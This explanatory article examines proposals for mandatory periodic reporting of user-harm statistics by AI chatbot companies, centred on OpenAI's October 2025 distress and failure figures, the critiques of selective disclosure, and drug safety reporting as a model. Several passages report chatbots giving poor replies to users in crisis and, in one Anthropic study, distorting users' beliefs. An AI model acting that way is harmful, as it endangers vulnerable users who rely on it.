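# Regular mandatory reporting of user harm statistics by AI chatbot companies

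## What OpenAI disclosed in October 2025, and the call to repeat it

Regular mandatory reporting of user harm statistics is a proposed duty on companies that run AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. At fixed intervals, each company would publish figures on how many of its users show signs of serious mental distress, how well the chatbot responds to them, and what harm the company knows followed. The idea drew new support after 27 October 2025, when OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users in a given week show signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI did not say when it would publish such estimates again.

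Three different quantities are easily confused here. A distress rate is the share of users or messages in a given period that show a distress indicator, which is language from the user that suggests suicidal planning, psychosis, mania or unhealthy reliance but is not a diagnosis. A failure rate is the share of the chatbot's replies in such conversations that fall short of a stated standard. An outcome count is the number of known real-world harms, such as suicide attempts, deaths or hospital admissions, that someone has linked to chatbot use. OpenAI published distress rates and some of the information needed to calculate a failure rate, but no outcome count.

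### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI published the estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a blog post about an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI gave each distress rate both as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages.

| Distress indicator | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
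| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The post does not give the numbers of people. Platformer calculated them in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* from ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, a total that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently given, as Raicu noted in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. By June 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*. A rate of 0.15% means 1.2 million people at 800 million users and 1.35 million at 900 million,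 so the headline count can grow by 150,000 while the distress rate stays the same.

The rows cannot be added together to get the number of users in distress because, as OpenAI pointed out in a footnote, some users show signs of more than one kind of risk. The number of people in at least one row could be anything from 1.2 million, if the categories overlap as much as possible, to just under 3 million, if they do not overlap at all. The number of users who show suicidal indicators over a year is even less certain. It could be anything from 1.2 million, if the same people showed them every week, to about 62 million, if an entirely new group did so each week. Neither yearly total is plausible, but the post contains nothing that would narrow the range.

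The suicide row needs careful reading because its two figures use different definitions. For users, OpenAI counted only explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. For messages, it also counted implicit indicators and suicidal ideation. Someone who hints at not wanting to live, without mentioning a plan, might therefore add to the message figure but not the user figure.

Because of this mismatch, the suicide figures can't be used for a calculation that the other rows allow. For emotional reliance, if both figures describe the same week and the same people, dividing 0.03 by 0.15 shows that flagged users sent, on average, a fifth as many flagged messages as the average user sent messages of all kinds. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, a flagged user sends an average of four flagged messages. The same division for suicide gives a third, but that result is meaningless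 because an unknown share of the flagged messages came from people outside the 0.15%.

All six figures are also less precise than they look. A rate of 0.01%, rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, a threefold range. OpenAI gave no margins of error, and it acknowledged that the automated classifier that labels the conversations must wrongly flag some of them to find a useful share of the true cases. The Pulitzer Center reported that the company has since said the estimates "come with uncertainty" and may change significantly.

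### How often ChatGPT responds badly

OpenAI's main claim in the post was that its updated model, a version of GPT-5 released on 3 October, gave replies that "do not fully comply with desired behavior" an estimated 65% to 80% less often than the version of 15 August. Before the release, OpenAI had worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. It set the standard for desired behavior itself, in detailed guides that it calls taxonomies.

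As evidence for the claim, OpenAI cited estimates from live traffic, ratings by clinicians, and automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Area | Fall in poor replies in live traffic, against GPT-5 of 15 August | Fall in poor replies as clinicians rated them, against GPT-4o | Replies that passed the automated test, August model and October model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
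| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (sample of 677) | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (sample of 630) | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (sample of 507) | 50%, then 97% |

Every comparison in the table favours the new model, so it very probably did improve, but it is harder to tell by how much. For psychosis and mania, the share of failing replies fell by 65% in live traffic, by 39% in the clinicians' ratings, and by 89% in the automated test (from 73% of replies to 8%). These figures differ partly because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model than the baseline in the other two columns.

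Part of the improvement also comes from how OpenAI built the tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical companion to the post, explains that the company built the test sets around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Those models were bound to score badly on such cases, so some of the later gain comes from how the cases were chosen. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. In the post, the share of failing responses on suicide and self-harm drops from 23% to 9%. The addendum measures whether replies contained content that OpenAI's policies forbid, and there the failing share drops from about 13% to 7% on self-harm intent and from about 20% to 11% on self-harm instructions. OpenAI also warned that none of these error rates represents average traffic.

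A bigger gap is that OpenAI published only the reduction in its failure rate for live traffic, not the rate itself. A 65% reduction could take the rate from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If, for illustration, one in ten of the 1.2 million people with suicidal indicators used to get a poor reply in a given week, 42,000 a week would still get one after the improvement. If it used to be one in a hundred, 4,200 would. The published figure is consistent with both, though they would be very different safety problems. "Do not fully comply" also covers both slightly clumsy and dangerous replies, so a reader cannot tell which sort became rarer.

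The clinicians' ratings are the closest thing in the disclosure to an outside judgement, although OpenAI chose and organised the panel. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and pairs of experts agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI called this "fair", which seems about right, because raters who each marked half the responses undesirable at random would agree half the time. Any failure rate based on such ratings is uncertain, because experts disagree about roughly a quarter of responses.

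### Harm that actually happened, and what caused it

OpenAI could in principle also have published a count, however incomplete, of the deaths, suicide attempts and hospital admissions it had learned of through complaints, lawsuits or its own reviews. The best-known collection of this kind comes from the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation outside the industry. Mills Rodrigo reported that by June 2026 it had gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals linked to chatbots, from 31 countries and mostly involving ChatGPT. People send in these accounts themselves, so the collection shows that such cases exist and what they look like. It can't be used to estimate how common they are, for example by dividing 450 by 900 million users.

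None of OpenAI's figures shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, though some press coverage took them that way. A picture caption in Landymore's *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering* presented the data as an insight into episodes "being caused by ChatGPT". But people who are already unwell also use chatbots. Platformer set the figures beside numbers from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group. Nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, and 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Those are yearly figures from one country and OpenAI's are weekly and worldwide, so subtracting one from the other would not show how much distress ChatGPT causes. They do show that a service with 800 million weekly users would have a great many users in crisis even if it harmed none of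 them.

The figures also do not show that ChatGPT is harmless. A chatbot could make a small number of people much worse while the overall distress rate barely moved. To find out whether chatbots make people worse, researchers would need to follow the same users over time or compare them with similar people who do not use chatbots, and they can do neither with a published percentage alone. A distress rate can even rise because people in trouble find the chatbot helpful and confide in it more. The rate is best read as an indication of how many people the chatbot's replies can help or hurt, so companies need to report a failure rate with it.

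### The calls for a recurring report

OpenAI ended its post by cautioning that because its tools evolve, future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". Earlier in the post, it said the estimates could change with its definitions, its methods of measurement, and its users' behaviour. The first two could change the estimates even if users' behaviour stayed the same. If OpenAI published 0.10% for suicidal planning next time, an outsider could not tell whether fewer people were in danger or the company had changed its definition.

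Steven Adler made the lack of any comparison his chief complaint. Adler had spent four years at OpenAI, where he led product safety work in 2021, and left in 2024. The day after the disclosure, The New York Times published his essay on it. He called the prevalence figures a "great first step" but faulted OpenAI for releasing them "without comparison to rates from the past few months", according to Tangermann, in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. OpenAI could probably have supplied such a comparison. It reported that poor replies in live traffic had fallen since August, and the natural way to find that out is to label sensitive conversations from both periods. (It might instead have run the old model on recent messages, in which case the earlier rates would have taken extra work.)

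Altman had announced that month that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for verified adults, on the ground that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Adler wanted to see the evidence. In an interview with WIRED, he urged OpenAI to release recurring transparency reports to "build trust and confidence among the public", as reported in GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*. Altman's decision strengthens Adler's argument. When a company relaxes a safeguard because it says a problem has shrunk, other people need a series of figures from before and after to check that claim.

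A week after the disclosure, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine published a broader critique through Georgetown Law (2025). All three had held senior posts at American consumer protection agencies. They objected that OpenAI had not described its method in detail, had not committed to updating the figures "on a regular cadence", and had not made clear how independent its clinicians were. They concluded that intermittent posts offering "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics" are not enough.

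They also wrote that OpenAI had not explained why it chose its categories and left out others, such as substance abuse disorder. This is a little unfair. OpenAI said it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and because its suicide work already covered the most acute form of depression. But it gave no reason for leaving out substance abuse, and the general point holds, since a company that picks its own categories can leave out whichever one looks worst.

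The Georgetown critics want much more than Adler's recurring report. They ask for real-time disclosure of safety data, clear and consistent criteria, and measures over time that let the public judge "whether harms are actually declining". Their list of interventions includes a public log of incidents, summary statistics on complaints, and independent audits that government agencies conduct or can at least review. Real-time disclosure suits the incident log but is a poor way to report a distress rate. The events are so rare, as OpenAI stressed, that small differences in measurement can change the result, and a daily figure would mostly be noise. Platformer hoped for updated data in six months or a year, which is a more realistic interval for this kind of estimate.

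Three weeks before the disclosure, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) had already called on AI companies to publish regular updates on their safety systems for teenagers, including how well those systems work in languages other than English. The October figures are worldwide averages, so they don't show that either.

### A promise or a legal duty

Together these demands point to a proposal with three parts: fixed dates, fixed definitions, and a duty the company cannot drop. Fixed dates stop a company from waiting for a good month to report. OpenAI released its figures alongside the news that its model had improved, and a company that chooses its own timing will tend to pick a similar moment. With fixed definitions, the same words describe the same users, messages and failures from one report to the next, and the company changes them only openly and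 in a way that keeps the old figures usable.

Making the reporting mandatory is the contentious part. A company that voluntarily commits to publishing something can still narrow, postpone or drop the commitment, with some damage to its reputation. OpenAI made a limited commitment of this kind in October 2025, when it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs on future models. It confirmed in the system card for GPT-5.1, the safety document that accompanied its next model, that both tests had become part of its review before release. These tests produce a failure rate on hard cases, and only when a new model comes out. OpenAI did not promise to report the share of users in distress. Nor is that share measured by the usage figures it released in October 2026, which put teenagers' average time on ChatGPT at under 15 minutes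 a day, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

If reporting were a legal duty, a legislature or regulator would decide what the figures must cover and when they are due, and could penalise companies that did not deliver them. The main argument for such a duty concerns incentives. Adler wrote in his newsletter, which Raicu quotes, that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". A company that publishes alone also risks bad press that its competitors can avoid by not measuring harm at all. A law would put them in the same position. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for a legislative commission in Virginia, similarly concluded that AI companies had not shown enough commitment to confirming safety voluntarily, and that legislation should close the information gap between them,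 the public and independent researchers.

However, OpenAI made its October 2025 disclosure without being legally required to. A company that expects to have to publish everything it measures might decide to measure less. That risk is a reason for a law to specify what a company must measure as well as what it must publish.

The Center for Humane Technology, which also distrusts voluntary promises, responded to Adler's essay in *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough*. It argued for product liability, which would let people harmed by a chatbot sue its maker as they can sue a carmaker. Liability applies case by case, after someone has been hurt and can prove the cause, whereas reporting covers everyone who uses the product and doesn't require that proof, but compensates nobody.

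California already calls for chatbot companies to report to its Office of Suicide Prevention, but the value of any such rule depends on its wording. If a statute set a deadline and let each company define "suicidal planning" for itself, the reports would arrive on time but could not be compared.

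## How one-off and selective figures mislead

Economists have an argument that a reporting law should be unnecessary, because companies with good figures will publish them and everyone will conclude that the companies that stay silent have bad ones. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about a product's quality.

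Suppose five chatbot companies have failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% in conversations about suicide. Each company knows its own rate and can either publish it truthfully or keep quiet. Customers know the five rates but not which company has which. If all five keep quiet, customers assume each has the average rate, 3%. That overstates the rates of the companies at 1% and 2%, so they publish. The silent companies now average 4%, which gives the company at 3% a reason to publish too. The silent average then rises to 4.5%, and the company at 4% publishes. Only the company at 5% is still silent, so customers can infer its rate. Economists call this process unravelling.

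Unravelling, which would make a missing failure rate as informative as a bad one, doesn't work for chatbots. The argument for it assumes that publishing costs little, that published figures are true, that customers know the company has a figure to publish, and that they think hard about why a company might not publish it. But chatbot companies' customers don't know what the companies have measured, and there is good evidence that people are too trusting when a company discloses nothing.

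### When silence is hard to read

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how unravelling stops when outsiders can't tell whether a company has the information at all. Suppose many companies are spread evenly over the same five failure rates, and only half have measured theirs. A silent company may be hiding a bad figure or may never have measured. Companies that know they are at 1%, 2% or 3% publish, and those that know they are at 4% or 5% stay silent. Customers' best guess for a silent company is then about 3.4%, which is lower than the real rate of any company hiding its figure. If 90% of companies have measured, the guess rises to about 4.3%, and only companies at 5% still gain by hiding.

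A lot depends on how sure outsiders are that a figure exists. They can be fairly sure in OpenAI's case, because the company produced distress rates once and presumably could again. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* also describes a tiny group of staff who search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. Outsiders know much less about a company that has never published such figures. They might learn of a withheld figure only from a leak, as they did with a report that Facebook shelved in 2021.

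Perversely, Dye's reasoning implies that readers should hold OpenAI's silence since October 2025 against it more than they hold silence against a rival that has told them less. The same reasoning suggests a modest legal remedy. A law could require every company to state what it has measured, even without requiring it to publish the results. This would make silence easier to interpret, though a company could still avoid disclosing anything by not measuring.

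Readers may not be suspicious enough when a figure is withheld, even if they know it exists. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose to show it to a receiver or send nothing. Senders could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. If unravelling worked, senders would show every number from 2 upwards, and receivers would take silence to mean 1.

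Senders showed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders showed nothing. Senders' predictions of receivers' guesses were accurate on average, and how much they hid depended strongly on those predictions. Hiding was therefore a sensible response to receivers' trust. If receivers guess 2.5 on average when they see nothing, a sender with a 1 or a 2 does better by hiding it.

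The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback, which would have shown them what had been withheld. Readers of a chatbot company's blog are in the same position, since they rarely find out what the company left unpublished.

Laboratory games involve small stakes and no press scrutiny, but Alan Mathios found something similar in American supermarkets. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), he compared sales of salad dressing before and after a federal law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most higher-fat ones did not, so shoppers could have inferred that an unlabeled dressing was probably high in fat. Yet sales of the highest-fat dressings fell significantly once the law took effect. Some shoppers had evidently not made that inference, and it would be much harder to infer a chatbot's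 suicide risk from missing figures.

### How selective publication flattered antidepressants

The best-measured case of selective publication comes from medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared what journals published about 12 antidepressants with what drug companies had given the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The comparison covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Companies had to register with the FDA any trial they wanted to use to support an application, so its files included the trials that went badly as well as those that went well.

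| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Journal article agreed with the FDA | Journal article presented the result as positive against the FDA's view | No journal article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive. The FDA counted 38 of 74 trials (51%) as positive. Selection also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journal figure was about a third too high. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%.

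When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, all 12 antidepressants still beat placebo. Selective publication had made a real effect look bigger. OpenAI's claim that its October 2025 model responded better than its predecessor may also overstate a real improvement.

The sponsors of the 11 trials in the fourth column published articles that conveyed a positive result the FDA had not found. Sponsors can easily do this by playing down the outcome that the trial set out to measure and stressing another. If a reporting law required chatbot companies to publish "a safety figure" every six months, a company could similarly choose whichever figure had improved.

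Turner and colleagues could not tell whether drug companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Chatbot companies publish on their own websites, so journal rejection cannot explain their missing figures. More importantly, the FDA had the complete set of trial results. No regulator holds the estimates that OpenAI did not publish, so nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the study for ChatGPT.

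### Choosing the best quarter

A company can mislead by choosing which figures to publish, even if every figure is calculated correctly. Suppose the true share of ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning stays at 0.15% all year, and OpenAI estimates it every quarter. The estimates have a standard deviation of 10% of the true rate, so about two-thirds of them fall between 0.135% and 0.165%. OpenAI then publishes only the lowest of the four.

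If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of four estimates is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the true value. The published figure would therefore be roughly 0.135%, about 10% too low. Compared with an accurate figure from the year before, it would look like a 10% improvement. With 800 million weekly users, about 120,000 fewer people would seem to be showing signs of suicidal planning, even though nothing had changed.

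The bias grows with the number of estimates a company can choose from. It is about 6% for the better of two and 16% for the best of twelve monthly estimates. A company can make the improvement look even larger by comparing its worst quarter with its best, provided the worst came first. With four estimates, that comparison shows an average fall of about 19%. The bias is smaller when all the estimates share the same error, because they then vary less.

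Publishing its best quarter also gives a company a reason to stop reporting. If it doesn't select the next figure, that figure will be about 11% higher on average and will look like a deterioration. A team that waits for the numbers to "settle", or holds them until a better model is ready, makes the same selection without meaning to. A fixed reporting date prevents both deliberate and unintentional selection.

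### Improvement from an unknown starting point

As Raicu noted, OpenAI used the subtitle of its October 2025 post to report a 65% to 80% reduction in poor replies. OpenAI did not give the rate of poor replies in live traffic before the reduction.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues that drew on OpenAI's data, found that users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. OpenAI estimated in October that 0.05% of messages had suicidal indicators. At that rate, ChatGPT would be replying to 9 million such messages a week.

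| Starting failure rate | Poor replies a week before | Poor replies a week after a 65% reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 900,000 | 315,000 |
| 1% | 90,000 | 31,500 |

A company that started with 10% poor replies would still have 3.5% after a 65% improvement, more than three times the rate of a company that started at 1% and never improved. So percentage reductions can't be used to rank companies by safety, and they tend to make companies that started badly look better than they are.

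### What OpenAI repeated after October 2025

OpenAI has since published a good deal about mental health, but it does not appear to have updated any of its three distress rates.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), its first post on the subject that year, announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify. It reported "encouraging engagement" with parental controls but gave no number. Much of the rest was about litigation. A court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. OpenAI did not say how many cases there were, although that number would have been a small start toward counting outcomes.

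OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up gradually and adding "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. It reports how much "safe-response performance" improved on deliberately difficult tests, but not the levels before or after.

A model can't respond safely more than 100% of the time, so a large improvement is possible only from a fairly low starting point. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe responses became one and a half times as large, that share was at most 67% before the update. The wording could also mean a rise of 50 percentage points, in which case the share was at most 50%.

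| Test | Reported improvement | Smallest possible share of unsafe responses before, if the improvement is relative | The same, if it is in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 14% | 16% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 28% | 39% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 34% | 52% |

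On either reading, ChatGPT had been failing at least a quarter of both kinds of suicide and self-harm tests. The tests used hard cases, so this does not mean it failed a quarter of real conversations. The failure rate after the update could be anything from near zero to very high. For example, a 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90% safe responses, or from 20% to 30%.

OpenAI did publish absolute scores, not just changes, for the safety summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The May figures also covered a different set of areas (suicide, self-harm and harm to others), so readers learned nothing new about psychosis or emotional reliance.

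In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT used it in a given week for "learning, information, skill-building, or productivity". That category is broad enough to cover most of what anyone does with a chatbot, and a teenager who asked about homework on Monday and suicide on Tuesday would count towards the figure. In August, the company launched a teen version of ChatGPT and planned to keep publishing what it learns about safe use by teenagers, according to Spielwarenmesse's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens*.

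OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presented an open set of tests that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It is a real contribution because it covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies, and other developers can use it. But a benchmark measures how well a model replies to test conversations, not how many users are in distress. By then, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. If the rate for suicidal planning was still 0.15%, more than 1.5 million of them were affected, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the rate had changed.

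OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, published on 7 October 2026, contained the company's first report on teenagers' use and introduced a tool for planning college applications. The figures that Geo News carried from it cover time and habits, and include no distress rate, failure rate or outcome count. Teenagers used ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager took one or ended the chat within five minutes.

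The reminder figure doesn't show how well the safeguard works, because some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by leaving the reminder out of a random sample of chats and comparing the two groups. The 2% matters more than the average because it could mean up to 20,000 teenagers in every million, and heavy users are an obvious group to check for signs of distress. On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s after its own tests.

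In a newsletter post that Raicu quotes, written before the October 2025 disclosure, Adler argued that what AI companies choose to reveal mostly makes them look in control of the problem. OpenAI's 2026 posts fit that description well, but they don't prove that it is hiding a bad distress rate. Companies get test results from ordinary engineering work, but they need a separate study of private conversations to estimate a distress rate. The lawsuits may also discourage disclosure, since any new estimate could end up as evidence in court. That would be an understandable reason for silence, but it would apply most strongly when the figures were bad.

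### What other companies have published

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, comes closest to OpenAI in what it has published. In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), it estimated that 2.9% of Claude conversations were for these emotional purposes. The two companies' figures can't be compared directly because most of these conversations would not contain a distress indicator, and because Anthropic measured a share of conversations while OpenAI counted users and messages.

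Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) reported test results in a more useful form than OpenAI's May post. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, against 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. Reporting this in OpenAI's style, as a 54% improvement, would hide the fact that the newer model still fell short in about one conversation in seven.

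*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, goes against Adler's generalisation. They examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming that someone was being persecuted. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but also that the potential for such harm had increased over time, which is an unflattering result for the company. Companies do sometimes volunteer bad news, but outsiders can't rely on them to do so.

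Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Character.AI do not appear to have published a distress rate for their chatbots. In December 2025, Microsoft released a study of 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot assistant, but it covered what people discuss and when.

Outside testing fills part of this gap. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent research organisation, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Newer models responded significantly better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes still struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as role-play about suicide. These results support OpenAI's claim to have improved and, unlike the companies' own figures, come from the same tests for every company. But because the users were simulated, the study can't show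 how many real users are in distress. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic, so outside testing still depends partly on what companies agree to share.

### Why a partial figure is still worth having

The public learns more from a voluntary snapshot than from no disclosure at all. Before OpenAI's disclosure in October 2025, an outsider estimating how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning each week could have guessed ten thousand or ten million. Afterwards, about a million was a reasonable working figure. Even the lowest of four quarterly estimates would have been good enough for deciding how many crisis counsellors a country might need, since a bias of 10% hardly matters for that. But the same bias could account for all of a claimed 10% fall in the problem. Similarly, doctors who relied on the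 antidepressant literature were right that the drugs beat placebo but wrong about the size of the difference.

A company that publishes alone also risks bad press, which discourages the next company from publishing. The senders in the experiment by Jin and colleagues based their choices on how they expected receivers to react, and there is no reason to think that companies pay less attention to likely reactions. If readers punish companies for disclosing figures and ignore those that stay silent, fewer companies will disclose.

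This is a good argument against treating OpenAI as the worst company because it is the one that published figures, but a weaker one against a legal duty, since no company would then have to go first. Until there is such a duty, critics who ask OpenAI for the starting levels behind its May 2026 results should, to be consistent, also ask Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI for any results at all.

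## How periodic drug safety reports work, and what carries over to chatbots

After regulators approve a new drug, its maker must normally send them safety reports on set dates and under set headings, so it can't report only the periods with good results. European regulators call these periodic safety update reports (PSURs). Their contents follow a standard from the ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies from Europe, the United States and Japan agree on common rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the current version as *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013).

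### Why regulators keep watching approved drugs

Companies test a new drug on a limited number of patients. EMA notes that trials often exclude people at higher risk or with other illnesses, provide little data on long-term treatment, and monitor patients more closely than ordinary doctors do. Trials can also miss rare harms by chance. If a drug causes severe liver injury in one patient in 10,000, a company that tests it on 3,000 people has a 74% chance of seeing no cases. If a million people then take it, about 100 will suffer the injury.

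Chatbot companies have the same problem. A failure that affects one reply in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 replies. Yet if ChatGPT answers 9 million messages that contain suicidal indicators each week, as OpenAI's 2025 figures imply, that failure would occur about 900 times a week.

### What goes into a report

Work on each report starts from the data lock point, the company's cutoff date for data. This date is normally based on the drug's first approval anywhere in the world, so that regulators in different countries can review the same data. If important information emerges while the company is writing the report, the company puts it in a separate late-breaking section.

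The report has 20 numbered sections. The company must complete all of them and must say so if it has no information for one. This rule prevents much selective disclosure, because a company can't leave out a section when the results are bad.

The company then tabulates the adverse reactions it has learned of, with the number since the last report (interval data) beside the total since the first approval (cumulative data). The cumulative total makes slow, rare harms easier to notice. Three cases in six months may look like chance, but at that rate there will be 30 after five years.

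The company then estimates exposure, the denominator, by working out how many patients took the drug, broken down by age, sex, dose, region and medical use where it can. If it can't count patients, it may use prescriptions or days of treatment, and as a last resort sales, even in tonnes. It must use the same method in each report unless it has good reason to change, and the report that introduces a change must give both the old and new calculations. Giving both addresses a problem OpenAI raised in October 2025, when it warned that its future figures might not be comparable with past ones.

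The company also lists its safety signals, which are information that suggests a new or changed risk worth investigating. For each one it gives the source, the date it became aware of the signal, the main data, and whether its investigation is still open. It closes a signal either by refuting it or by classifying it as a potential or identified risk.

In one of EMA's examples, a drug is already known to cause neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells. The company receives a well-documented report of agranulocytosis, a near-total loss of those cells that leaves the patient open to dangerous infections. The report counts as a new signal even though the underlying risk was known, because the outcome is much worse. If the company investigates and confirms the link, it closes the signal as an identified risk and considers whether the drug's label needs a stronger warning.

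The company then weighs the drug's risks against its benefits, separately for each approved use. A risk of agranulocytosis might be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a treatment for a mild rash. Finally, the company proposes any label changes or further studies it thinks necessary.

### From the deadline to a decision

The company has 70 days from the data lock point to submit a report covering up to a year, and 90 days if the report covers a longer period. Under EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VII* (2013), the agency's safety committee then appoints an assessor if the drug has a single EU-wide authorisation. The assessor has 60 days to write a preliminary assessment. The company and the committee's members can comment until day 90, and the assessor updates the assessment by day 105.

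At its next meeting, the committee adopts the assessment and recommends keeping the drug's authorisation as it is, varying it (for example, by adding a warning to the label), suspending it or revoking it. The committee can also ask for a new safety study. The authorities' decisions to vary, suspend or revoke an authorisation are legally binding.

This is thorough but slow. If a patient has a reaction on the first day of a 12-month reporting period, the updated assessment may not be ready for almost a year and a half.

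### How often companies report

Europe has a default reporting timetable for drugs when neither the authorisation nor EMA's published list sets the dates. The American timetable is in *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a federal regulation published online in the eCFR.

| | EU default | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two years | Every six months | Every quarter |
| Third year | Yearly | Every quarter |
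| Fourth year | Yearly | Yearly |
| Later | Every three years | Yearly |
| Time allowed to submit | 70 days, or 90 if the period exceeds a year | 30 days for a quarterly report, 60 for a yearly one |

The European years run from the start of marketing, and the American years from approval. Europe also requires reports every six months before marketing starts. Over the first five years, a company would have to file 6 reports under the European default and 14 under the American rule. The FDA can change the schedule, for example by requiring quarterly reports again after it approves a major change to a drug.

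EMA's list overrides the European default and sets a reporting interval for each active substance according to its risk. EMA gives priority to new products with little safety data, products that have changed significantly, drugs that vulnerable or poorly studied groups are likely to take, and drugs that could be misused or cause dependency. It also considers how many people use the drug. A chatbot popular with teenagers would meet nearly all of these criteria.

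The intervals on the list run from six months to 13 years. In *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports*, Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues (2024) found that 1,188 of the list's 3,085 entries in February 2022 had a 13-year interval. Most were old drugs without pressing safety problems. But all 1,188 had a data lock point in 2025, and regulators expected to handle only about 868 other substances in a typical year.

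To spread out the work, Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues asked staff at national regulators to propose intervals for 45 substances and built a statistical model to predict their answers. A drug's age had the clearest influence on the interval. A recent safety signal that had needed regulatory action shortened the predicted interval by about five months. They estimated that regulators could clear the backlog by 2038 if they assessed 15% more substances a year.

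The model reproduces regulators' judgement without testing whether more frequent reports catch harm sooner, so legislators can't use it to determine how often chatbot companies should report. It does show that requiring reports more often is useful only if enough people are available to read them.

### Why urgent cases travel separately

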